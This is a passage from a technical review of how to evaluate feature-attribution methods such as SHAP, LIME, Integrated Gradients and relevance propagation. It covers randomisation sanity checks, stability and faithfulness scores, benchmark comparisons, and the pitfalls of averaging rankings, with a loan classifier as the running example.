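The procedure works on one layer at a time. It divides the layer's weights into groups. In a fully connected layer, all the weights that leave one input unit form a group, and in a convolutional layer each output channel is a group. A random mask Mᵢ keeps some groups and sets the others to zero. For each mask, the tester records the change in the predicted probability, ΔPᵢ, and the Spearman correlation ρᵢ between the explanations before and after. Two sums then give each group a prediction score and an explanation score:

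prediction: Σ (1 − ΔPᵢ) Mᵢ, explanation: Σ ρᵢ Mᵢ

A group gets a high prediction score if the prediction tends to stay the same when the mask keeps that group. Sensitivity consistency is the Spearman correlation between the two lists of scores, averaged over the layers.

Suppose a layer has groups A, B and C, and three masks keep one group each. The probability changes by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, which gives prediction scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7. The explanation scores are the explanations' correlations with the original, which are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. Both sets of scores rank the groups A, C, B, so the consistency is 1. It would also be 1 if the correlations were 0.99, 0.97 and 0.98, so consistency doesn't measure how much the explanation changes.

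Tan tested six methods: the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation, GradCAM and DeepLIFT, which distributes the difference between the output and a reference output over the features. The models were a four-layer network for handwritten digits (MNIST, 98.5 per cent accuracy), a ResNet-18 for small photographs (CIFAR-10, 93.2 per cent) and a MobileNetV3 for traffic signs (97.7 per cent). The parameter test used 100 images and 10,000 masks per layer, with a masking rate of 0.8.

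On the digits, Integrated Gradients had the highest average consistency for parameters, 0.32, followed by Guided Backpropagation with 0.29. GradCAM had 0.14, and the other methods were between 0.2 and 0.3. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients fell by 0.25 to about 0.07, and Guided Backpropagation fell by 0.27 to about 0.02. Relevance propagation fell to the level of a random explanation, while DeepLIFT stayed above 0.1. The results for traffic signs were similar to those for CIFAR-10, though Guided Backpropagation did somewhat better. In the first two layers, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT scored highest, while the gradient, relevance propagation and GradCAM were no better than random explanations.

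In all three networks, the convolutional layers were more consistent than the fully connected ones. Tan suggests that units in fully connected layers depend more on each other, so removing some of them damages the rest. He recommends measuring consistency on a convolutional layer, but a typical loan classifier has no convolutional layers.

A second version of the score masks parts of the input instead of the weights, using 1,000 images and 5,000 masks per image. On the digits, nearly all methods averaged above 0.6. On CIFAR-10, relevance propagation dropped from 0.609 to −0.012 and GradCAM scored only 0.052, while DeepLIFT scored 0.351. Tan also asked 21 people to rate explanations of a larger image model. Integrated Gradients and GradCAM did well both with the raters and on the input version of the score. A comparison of so few methods is weak evidence that the score matches human judgement,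 and people's ratings don't show whether an explanation is true to the model.

Sensitivity consistency tests large changes rather than small ones, since this masking rate removes most of a layer's weights. Tan acknowledges that such heavy masking may produce models that behave abnormally. The two sums also share a source of error. If the random masks keep group A 2,050 times and group B 1,950 times, A has an advantage in both lists, regardless of the predictions and explanations. Dividing each sum by the number of masks that kept the group would remove this effect. The random explanation that Tan used as a control doesn't reveal the problem, because its correlations average zero.

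The score also assumes that an explanation should stay the same when the prediction does, which is debatable. A change in the weights can alter how the model computes a particular prediction without altering the prediction itself, as in the four-feature network, and a correct explanation should then change.

Tan left out LIME because of the computing time. The parameter test would require 4 million explanations for 100 loan applicants and four layers. LIME uses 5,000 altered copies of the applicant's data for each explanation, so it would have to evaluate the network 20 billion times. Fewer masks would be enough for fc4, which has only 16 groups.

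### Pruning and retraining

Pruning removes the weights that contribute least, so it is closer to what a company might do to its model. In a chapter of his dissertation, *Evaluable Explainability and Applications to 3D Vision*, Tan (2025) compared explanations from a small digit classifier and a ResNet-18 with those from pruned versions of the same networks. He chose which weights to remove either by estimating how much their removal would affect the loss or by using a simpler estimate based on gradients. His illustrated examples show networks with 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of their parameters removed.

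Tan recorded the model's accuracy, its loss and the share of its predictions that matched the original network's. To compare explanations, he used Spearman's coefficient, the share of features whose scores kept their sign, and top-k overlap. Prediction agreement is the most useful of the model measures because a pruned network can keep the same accuracy even when its predictions change, if it gains as many correct predictions as it loses.

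Tan also ran a version in which he fine-tuned the networks, or trained them further. Fine-tuning after pruning can restore the old predictions through different weights, so the predictions may agree again while the attributions still differ. Testers should therefore measure both quantities before and after fine-tuning.

Retraining from scratch can change a model substantially even when its accuracy barely changes. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained three networks of different sizes on each of eight tabular datasets. On HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset, the three networks' training accuracies were between 85.0 and 85.6 per cent, but their predictions did not all agree for 125 of the 500 test rows. For each of those applicants, at least one pair of explanations described opposite predictions, so the explanations in that pair should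 differ.

To judge how a monthly retraining affects the explanations, the lender can train the network twice on the old data with different seeds and compare the two sets of explanations. If the new month's explanations differ from the old month's by no more than those two sets differ from each other, the new data probably didn't cause the change. The comparison should include only applicants whose raw scores changed little between models.

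### Small changes to the input

Input stability needs a separate measurement. Two common scores look for the worst case among inputs x′ near x. If e(x) is the explanation of x, the local Lipschitz score is

max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

and maximum sensitivity is the largest value of ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ within a fixed distance of x. Lower is better for both. They depend on the size of the attributions, so multiplying every score by 100 makes a method look 100 times less stable. Because testers estimate the maximum from random samples, it also tends to rise with the number of samples.

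Vascotto and colleagues wanted a score that could be compared across methods. They created 100 altered copies of a data row, discarded those the network assigned to a different class, and averaged the Spearman correlations between the original row's explanation and those of the remaining copies. They state that the score always lies between 0 and 1, but an average of Spearman correlations can be negative.

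To keep the altered rows realistic, they sort the validation data into clusters of about ten rows and pick a central row, the medoid, from each. They then move the applicant's numerical values towards one of the five medoids nearest to that of the applicant's own cluster. By default the move covers 5 per cent of the distance on average, so an income of 50,000 with a medoid at 70,000 would become about 51,000. Each categorical value has a 5 per cent chance of changing to the medoid's. Rows altered this way gave higher stability than rows with plain random noise, so scores from the two designs aren't comparable.

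The eight-dataset study combined DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation either by their rankings or by their mean scores. The first two columns of results show the share of test rows with a stability of at least 0.80. The last two show how often the three networks did not all predict the same class, for rows above and below that threshold under the ranking method.

| Dataset | Stable, rankings (%) | Stable, mean (%) | Disagreement, stable rows (%) | Disagreement, other rows (%) |
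|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beans | 81.8 | 95.2 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Cancer | 74.0 | 100.0 | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| Mushroom | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| White wine | 34.0 | 67.5 | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Adult | 70.5 | 79.9 | 6.2 | 19.3 |
| Bank | 72.3 | 61.0 | 4.0 | 9.8 |
| HELOC | 72.0 | 74.6 | 17.8 | 43.6 |
| Ocean | 84.7 | 69.5 | 14.8 | 19.7 |

On Adult, Bank and HELOC, the networks disagreed two to three times as often about rows with unstable explanations. Input stability may therefore help predict which applicants a retrained model would treat differently, though it was almost no help on the beans and cancer data. The mushroom networks were 100 per cent accurate, yet almost none of their explanations reached the threshold, so an accurate model can still have unstable explanations.

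A year later, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, used the same stability score to compare LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT on one neural network for each of five datasets:

| Dataset | Test rows | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Bank | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| HELOC | 500 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Cancer | 50 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
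| White wine | 200 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.93 |

Vascotto and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP are unstable, and they left both out of their main analysis. The gap is very large, but SHAP's scores are low enough to raise doubts about the settings. Its average on the cancer data is 0.17, which is hardly better than chance, because with 15 features the coefficient for two unrelated lists has a standard deviation of 0.27. On a linear model with standardised features, SHAP with average background values and DeepLIFT with a zero reference give the same attributions. The cancer and wine data contain no categorical columns, so shared zeros can't have raised DeepLIFT's scores there.

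Sampling noise is a likely cause of SHAP's low stability on the wine data. If its stability without that noise were as high as DeepLIFT's, a similarity of 0.39 between repeated explanations of the same row would be enough to lower it to 0.36. With only nine features, Kernel SHAP could have avoided the noise by evaluating all 510 feature sets. Explaining each unchanged row twice would show how much of the instability comes from the input and how much from the sampling.

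The stability of attributions under small input changes depends on the network as well as the method. In the wine experiments of Lin and colleagues, Shapley values changed less when the network had been trained with more weight decay, a penalty on large weights, while accuracy stayed about the same. Their theorem for input changes explains this because it limits the change in the Shapley values to 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖, where L is the steepest slope of the model anywhere, and weight decay tends to reduce L. Comparisons of input stability should therefore use the same network for every method.

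### Three methods on one linear model

The four-feature network shows why these stability scores can't replace a randomisation test. The table compares SHAP, the gradient and the earlier control that returns only each feature's distance from its average. The first row uses the small change to the output weights from the beginning of this section, and the last row uses the random output weights (−1, 0.5) from the earlier test.

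| Measure | Better | SHAP | Gradient | Distance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution change / output change | Lower | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Local Lipschitz score | Lower | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Signed rank correlation after randomising the output layer | Not near 1 | −0.80 | −0.95 | 1 |

The control ignores the model, yet it has the best parameter stability of the three and better input stability than SHAP. SHAP and the gradient both describe this model correctly, but their Lipschitz scores are 2.5 and 0 respectively, because only the SHAP attributions have to change with the applicant's data.

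## Why one score does not rank attribution methods

A randomisation test can detect an attribution method whose explanations don't depend on the model, even if the method has perfect stability scores. But the test doesn't justify ranking methods by how similar their explanations remain after randomisation, with the lowest score in first place. Dependence on the model is necessary for an explanation to be correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation is correct.

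### What a pass and a failure show

Suppose a programming error moves each SHAP score one column to the right, and the last score to the first column. In the four-feature network used earlier to check the code, the scores (2.5, 2, −0.5, −0.75) become (−0.75, 2.5, 2, −0.5). With the random output weights, (−1.5, −2, −0.5, 0.25) becomes (0.25, −1.5, −2, −0.5). The rank correlation between the trained and random explanations is −0.8 with or without the error, because the error reorders both lists in the same way. For the same reason, the error doesn't change Pearson's correlation, cosine similarity or top-k overlap, whichever layer the tester randomises. It also doesn't change repeat similarity, input stability or complexity. An explanation that gives every feature the wrong score therefore passes these tests whenever the correct one does.

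A faithfulness check detects the error. The correct scores rank features 1 and 2 highest, and setting those two to their averages lowers the output from 3.25 above its average to 1.25 below. The faulty scores rank features 2 and 3 highest, and setting those two to their averages lowers the output only to 1.75 above.

A failure is stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose the tester randomises the whole network with several seeds, the new outputs are unrelated to the old ones, and the controls behave as expected. If the explanations still match the originals as closely as two runs on the unchanged model match each other, they don't depend on what the network learned, at least for these inputs. Chaszczewicz (2023) warns in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that such a failure doesn't prove the method is insensitive to weights everywhere, since the architecture alone may be enough to produce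 a plausible explanation for a particular task.

Defenders of the test can reply that Adebayo and colleagues designed it to catch explanations that are independent of the model, and that it does so without needing known correct scores. Such explanations can look convincing, as the edge detector did. Critics such as Binder and colleagues agree that changing the parameters should change the explanation, but they blame the failures of some methods on other causes. This defence justifies rejecting a method that fails a well-controlled test, but not ranking the methods that pass. On the four-feature network, the gradient had a correlation of −0.95 after randomisation and SHAP had −0.80, although both described the model correctly.

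### Opposite rankings under randomisation and occlusion

Binder and colleagues came to doubt such rankings because a different test, occlusion, reversed them. Occlusion hides the parts of an input that an explanation scores highest and measures how far the prediction falls. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should fall quickly.

They ran both tests on three image classifiers, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, and averaged all results over the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), the earlier version of their paper, gives the details. For the randomisation test, they reinitialised the layers from the output downwards and compared explanations by SSIM. For the occlusion test, they took the 30 regions of each image with the highest average attribution and replaced them one after another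 with patches 8 or 15 pixels wide from a blurred copy. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so the altered image is a less unusual input for the network than one with random patches.

Guided Backpropagation and several variants of relevance propagation did badly in the randomisation test but clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in the occlusion test. A researcher who used only the randomisation test would have discarded the methods that best identified the regions the prediction depended on.

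This doesn't make occlusion the correct test. Binder and colleagues concede that a partly blurred photograph is not a realistic input, and that hiding the regions another way would give different scores. They add that a randomised network is also unrealistic, and that nobody would use one in practice.

Occlusion tests may also give a high score to a method whose output barely depends on the model. Guided Backpropagation and the form of relevance propagation that follows only positive contributions both discard negative terms during the backward pass. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) proved in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that in a random network with one very wide hidden layer, such methods return approximately the input. A unit is active only if its weight vector has a positive dot product with the input. The plain gradient adds the active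 units' weight vectors with both positive and negative signs, so they largely cancel. When the negative terms are discarded, the remaining vectors all lean towards the input, so their sum points in nearly the same direction as the input.

For a table with standardised features, the explanation of such a network would be roughly the applicant's distances from the average, which are the control that ignores the model. Zheng and colleagues believe this alignment accounts for both results because it makes the attributions insensitive to random weights and, in a trained network, shows which input information the model uses. But many ImageNet photographs contain one central object, and a method may do well under occlusion just by highlighting that object, whatever the model has learned.

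The tester can also run the occlusion test on a control that doesn't use the model, such as an edge detector for images or each feature's distance from its average for tabular data. If hiding the control's top features lowers the prediction almost as fast as hiding the attribution method's top features, the occlusion score is weak evidence that the method reflects the model.

The gap between two methods' scores can also depend on how many features are removed and which model is being explained. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), LIME explanations of a neural network scored 0.984 and SHAP explanations scored 0.839 with three features removed. With 41 removed, the scores were 0.773 and 0.703, and with 82 they were practically equal. On XGBoost, a model made of many small decision trees, both methods scored about 0.62 at every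 step.

### Dependence on the task

A method can also fail the randomisation test because the task leaves little room for the explanation to change. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so the digit is the right thing to highlight for a trained network, and a random network may respond to it as well. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe the task as a confounder, because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the tester explains. They propose averaging the effect of randomisation over several tasks:

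Λ(x) = Σ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

The sum runs over the tasks t. S is the explanation of image x, Mₜ is the model trained on task t, M′ is the random model, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The original test is the case with only standard tasks.

Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which the relevant part of the image is not obvious. In one, they deleted the lower half of 50% of the digits, and the network had to detect the deletion. For a complete digit, Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different explanations for the trained and the random network.

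Their other tasks used two objects. Some digit images also contained a rectangle or a circle, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the added shape. Both reached 0.99 accuracy. For photographs, the researchers placed two small ImageNet pictures in one image, for example an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the picture from the first group of five classes, here the espresso. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77 per cent accuracy.

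In the two-object examples, both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered. With a random network, or with the ResNet-18 before fine-tuning, they highlighted both objects. Guided Backpropagation can therefore respond to what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, even when carried out carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between methods. However, they compared example images by eye, without similarity scores, and covered only two methods. Their evidence also does not contradict the 2018 result for ordinary photographs, which most users of these methods want to explain.

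The two-object design would be easy to adapt to loan data. The tester could join the records of two unrelated applicants into one row of 40 features and let only the first applicant determine the label. A good attribution for a well-trained network should give the second applicant's 20 features scores near zero. After full randomisation, both halves should receive similar scores, so the explanation could change substantially. The design tests both faithfulness and parameter sensitivity on the same model.

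*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* is weaker evidence of task dependence than its main result suggests. It compared an Inception image classifier with BERT, a language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to recognise positive and negative film reviews. The explanations seemed to change more for text. The researchers drew new weights ten times per layer and checked this pattern on ten examples. However, the main comparison used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. By Spearman's coefficient, typical similarity after randomisation was close to zero for both. The models also have different architectures, so even a real difference might not come from the task.

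### LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets

The benchmark by Pereira and colleagues shows how far rankings can differ on tabular data, even without a randomisation test. It includes LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which scores each feature by how much the prediction changes when the feature takes its average value. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, but no neural network, on each of the 32 datasets, which have between 4 and 1,776 features.

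They explained up to five test rows per class that all three models had classified correctly, and up to five that all three had got wrong. They then sorted the results into ten groups by the models' F1 scores. The table gives the average of the ten group means for the correctly classified rows:

| Measure | Better | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | Higher | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
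| Selectivity | Lower | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Average sensitivity | Lower | 0.22 | 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Maximum sensitivity | Lower | 0.32 | 2.06 | 1.99 |
| Complexity | Lower | 3.26 | 3.45 | 2.05 |

The faithfulness estimate measures how well the attributions match the changes in the prediction when the tester alters features. Pereira and colleagues report it with the sign reversed, so that lower is better for every score. Selectivity measures how much of the prediction remains as the tester removes features in order of importance. The two sensitivity scores measure input stability, using 20 slightly altered copies of each row.

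The choice between Kernel SHAP and LIME depends on whether faithfulness or input stability matters more. The comparison covers 20 groups, counting correctly and wrongly classified rows separately. Kernel SHAP was more faithful in 19 of them, but LIME had the lower average sensitivity in all 20, meaning it was more stable under input changes.

The settings may explain much of this. LIME used a very narrow kernel width of 0.1. Under the kernel formula of Ribeiro and colleagues, a copy in which 20 features each differ by 0.1 has a weight of exp(−20), or about two billionths. LIME fitted a ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. If nearly all copies have such tiny weights, the penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero, and scores that are always close to zero can be very stable without being informative. Pereira and colleagues also suspect the kernel width, and limit their criticism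 of LIME to the parameters they tested.

Kernel SHAP had only 200 samples per explanation, while the datasets averaged 93 features. The SHAP package's default for 93 features is 2,234 samples. Sampling noise may therefore explain much of Kernel SHAP's apparent instability.

Feature ablation has an advantage on the faithfulness estimate because both work in almost the same way, as Pereira and colleagues point out. If the test replaces one feature at a time with the same average values that the ablation method uses, ablation gets a perfect score by construction. A small example shows why this can be misleading. Suppose a lender's model gives 1 point if the applicant has collateral or a guarantor, and 0.1 points for a savings account:

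f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.1x₃

An applicant has all three, and the baseline for each feature is 0. Removing either the collateral or the guarantor alone doesn't change the output, because the other is still there. Ablation gives the scores (0, 0, 0.1), while SHAP gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.1). The changes from removing one feature at a time are also (0, 0, 0.1), so their correlation with the attribution is 1 for ablation and −1 for SHAP. But removing SHAP's top two features lowers the output from 1.1 to 0.1, whereas removing ablation's top feature and either of the other two lowers it only to 1. SHAP therefore does worse than ablation when the tester removes features singly, but better when the tester removes two together.

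Selectivity gives ablation less of an advantage because it removes features cumulatively, and the three methods score almost equally on it. In three of the ten groups of correctly classified rows, LIME's mean maximum sensitivity is lower than its mean average sensitivity. The largest of 20 changes can't be smaller than their average, so the two measures probably used different altered copies or different scaling.

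Even measures with similar names can disagree. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), which also used tabular data, found that LIME had higher fidelity than SHAP but lower faithfulness. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), fidelity for LIME usually means how closely its simple linear model reproduces the original model's outputs near the input. A linear model can do this well and still divide the credit wrongly, for instance between two features that almost always change together.

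### Parameter sensitivity as one property among several

*Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) compared attribution methods on five properties, including parameter randomisation. It used two networks that classified simulated maps of the Earth's temperature by decade. One was convolutional, and the other was a fully connected network that received each map as a list of 13,680 temperatures, so it treated its inputs much as a tabular classifier does. The methods included Deep SHAP but not LIME or Kernel SHAP.

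To put all the measures on one scale, the researchers converted each score q into a skill score relative to the score q_r of a random explanation:

skill = 1 − q / q_r if the best possible score is 0, and (q − q_r) / (1 − q_r) if it is 1

A skill of 1 is perfect, and a skill of 0 is no better than the reference. In a randomisation test, the best similarity is 0. If the reference were new random scores for every run, its rank correlation would already be near 0, and the formula would divide by a number close to 0. Bommer and colleagues therefore designed the reference to violate each property as strongly as possible.

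On the fully connected network, all methods had similar skills in input stability, between 0.85 and 0.93. They differed in faithfulness and parameter sensitivity, and their rankings on these two properties were nearly opposite. Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and one form of relevance propagation were the most faithful, with skills of up to 0.6. The gradient and its smoothed versions were less faithful but did better in the randomisation test of parameter sensitivity, where skills ranged from 0.58 to 0.99. The convolutional network showed the same trade-off, but the results for input stability, complexity and localisation (whether the explanation highlights an expected region) depended on the architecture.

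The more faithful methods here all multiply by the input, which stays the same when the network's parameters are randomised. Their attributions before and after randomisation therefore share a factor, which explains part of the trade-off. Multiplying by the input lets these methods measure contributions, which improves their results in the faithfulness tests, but it also lowers their rank in the randomisation test.

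The ranking of methods can change even when only one property is measured. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested the input stability of ten methods on three medical datasets. When they altered images deliberately to disturb the explanations, a clear group of stable methods emerged. With natural disturbances such as compression and low contrast, some methods kept the scores of individual pixels stable, while others only kept the highlighted regions in the same place. Rankings by parameter sensitivity also depend on the test used. Efficient MPRT ranks Guided Backpropagation above the gradient, while the ordinary test ranks it below.

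### How averaging can reverse a ranking

When measures disagree, researchers often rescale them and take an average. That average depends on choices that have nothing to do with the explanations, so it is not a neutral summary. The invented example below uses two measures, and higher is better on both. For each measure, min-max scaling sets the worst method to 0 and the best to 1. The last three columns show averages of the scaled scores.

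| Method | Faithfulness | Stability | Equal weights | Faithfulness counts double | Equal weights, D included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.00 | – | – | 0.38 |

Method B ranks first when the measures have equal weight and method D is excluded, but A ranks first if faithfulness counts double. Adding D also puts A first, even though the unscaled scores of A and B don't change and D is worse than A on both measures. D's stability of 0 widens the range used for scaling, so the scaled difference in stability between A and B shrinks from 0.67 to 0.25. A researcher could change the winner by including one unstable method.

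Averaging ranks doesn't solve the problem. Without D, A and B each have a first and a second place, so they tie. With D, B falls to third place in faithfulness, and A takes the lead.

Min-max scaling can also turn a negligible difference into a large one. In the 32-dataset benchmark, the three methods' selectivity scores lie within 0.014 of each other, but after scaling, ablation has 1, LIME 0.58 and Kernel SHAP 0. The scaled gap between ablation and Kernel SHAP is almost the same as for average sensitivity, where their unscaled scores differ by a factor of more than four. Skill scores like those of Bommer and colleagues use a fixed reference, so they avoid this effect and don't change when someone adds a method. But the average of several skill scores still depends on the weights and on the list of measures. Including two measures of nearly the same property, such as average and maximum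 sensitivity, gives that property twice the weight.

### What a comparison should report

A report should give the result of the randomisation test as a pass or a failure, along with the similarity after full randomisation, the repeat similarity, the chance level and the correlation between the outputs of the original and randomised models. A method passes if its similarity after randomisation is clearly below its repeat similarity. If LIME's repeat similarity is 0.5 and its similarity after randomisation is 0.4, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.55, the result is undecided, and the tester needs more samples or more random draws.

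The other properties need separate scores, each with an interval. For faithfulness and input stability on one trained network, the tester can calculate the interval from the difference between two methods' scores for each applicant. As with the randomisation test, a more general claim needs several networks and datasets, and the interval should then reflect the variation between them.

Including at least one model with known correct attributions also helps. *XAI-Units* (2025) runs six attribution methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on handcrafted models for tabular data and on trained networks for comparison. With a handcrafted model, the shifted SHAP columns would be obvious immediately, because every score would be wrong in the same way.

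Researchers can remove every method that another method beats on all measures and list the rest, rather than name a winner. In the invented example, this leaves A and B, regardless of how the measures are weighted or whether D is included. In the loan comparison, DLBacktrace had the best MPRT scores and SHAP had the lowest complexity, a difference that a single ranking would have hidden.

In the 32-dataset benchmark, feature ablation has better averages than Kernel SHAP on all five measures. Its lead in selectivity and maximum sensitivity is small, though, and in two of the ten groups its maximum sensitivity is higher than Kernel SHAP's. The published tables give minimum, mean and maximum values but no intervals, and Kernel SHAP was limited to 200 samples. It would therefore be better not to narrow the list to ablation and LIME until someone repeats the comparison with more samples for Kernel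 SHAP.

The choice among the remaining methods depends on what the explanation is for. Bommer and colleagues recommend deciding which properties matter for the task, calculating skill scores for those properties, and only then choosing a method. For their fully connected network they wanted faithful, concise explanations and chose a form of relevance propagation, but suggested adding a smoothed gradient because it responds more strongly to the parameters. For a loan classifier, the priorities might be:

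| Use of the explanation | Most relevant results |
|---|---|
| Telling applicants the main reasons for a decision | Faithfulness of the top three features, agreement between repeated runs |
| Finding which predictions a broken data column affects | Faithfulness to the columns the model uses, a pass in the randomisation test |
| Comparing explanations before and after monthly retraining | Parameter stability relative to the change in outputs |
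| Reviewing disputed refusals | Results for individual applicants, including the worst ones |

The tester should write down the intended use and the measures before calculating any scores. Otherwise, with five measures and a free choice of weights, the tester can often find a combination that puts a favoured method first.
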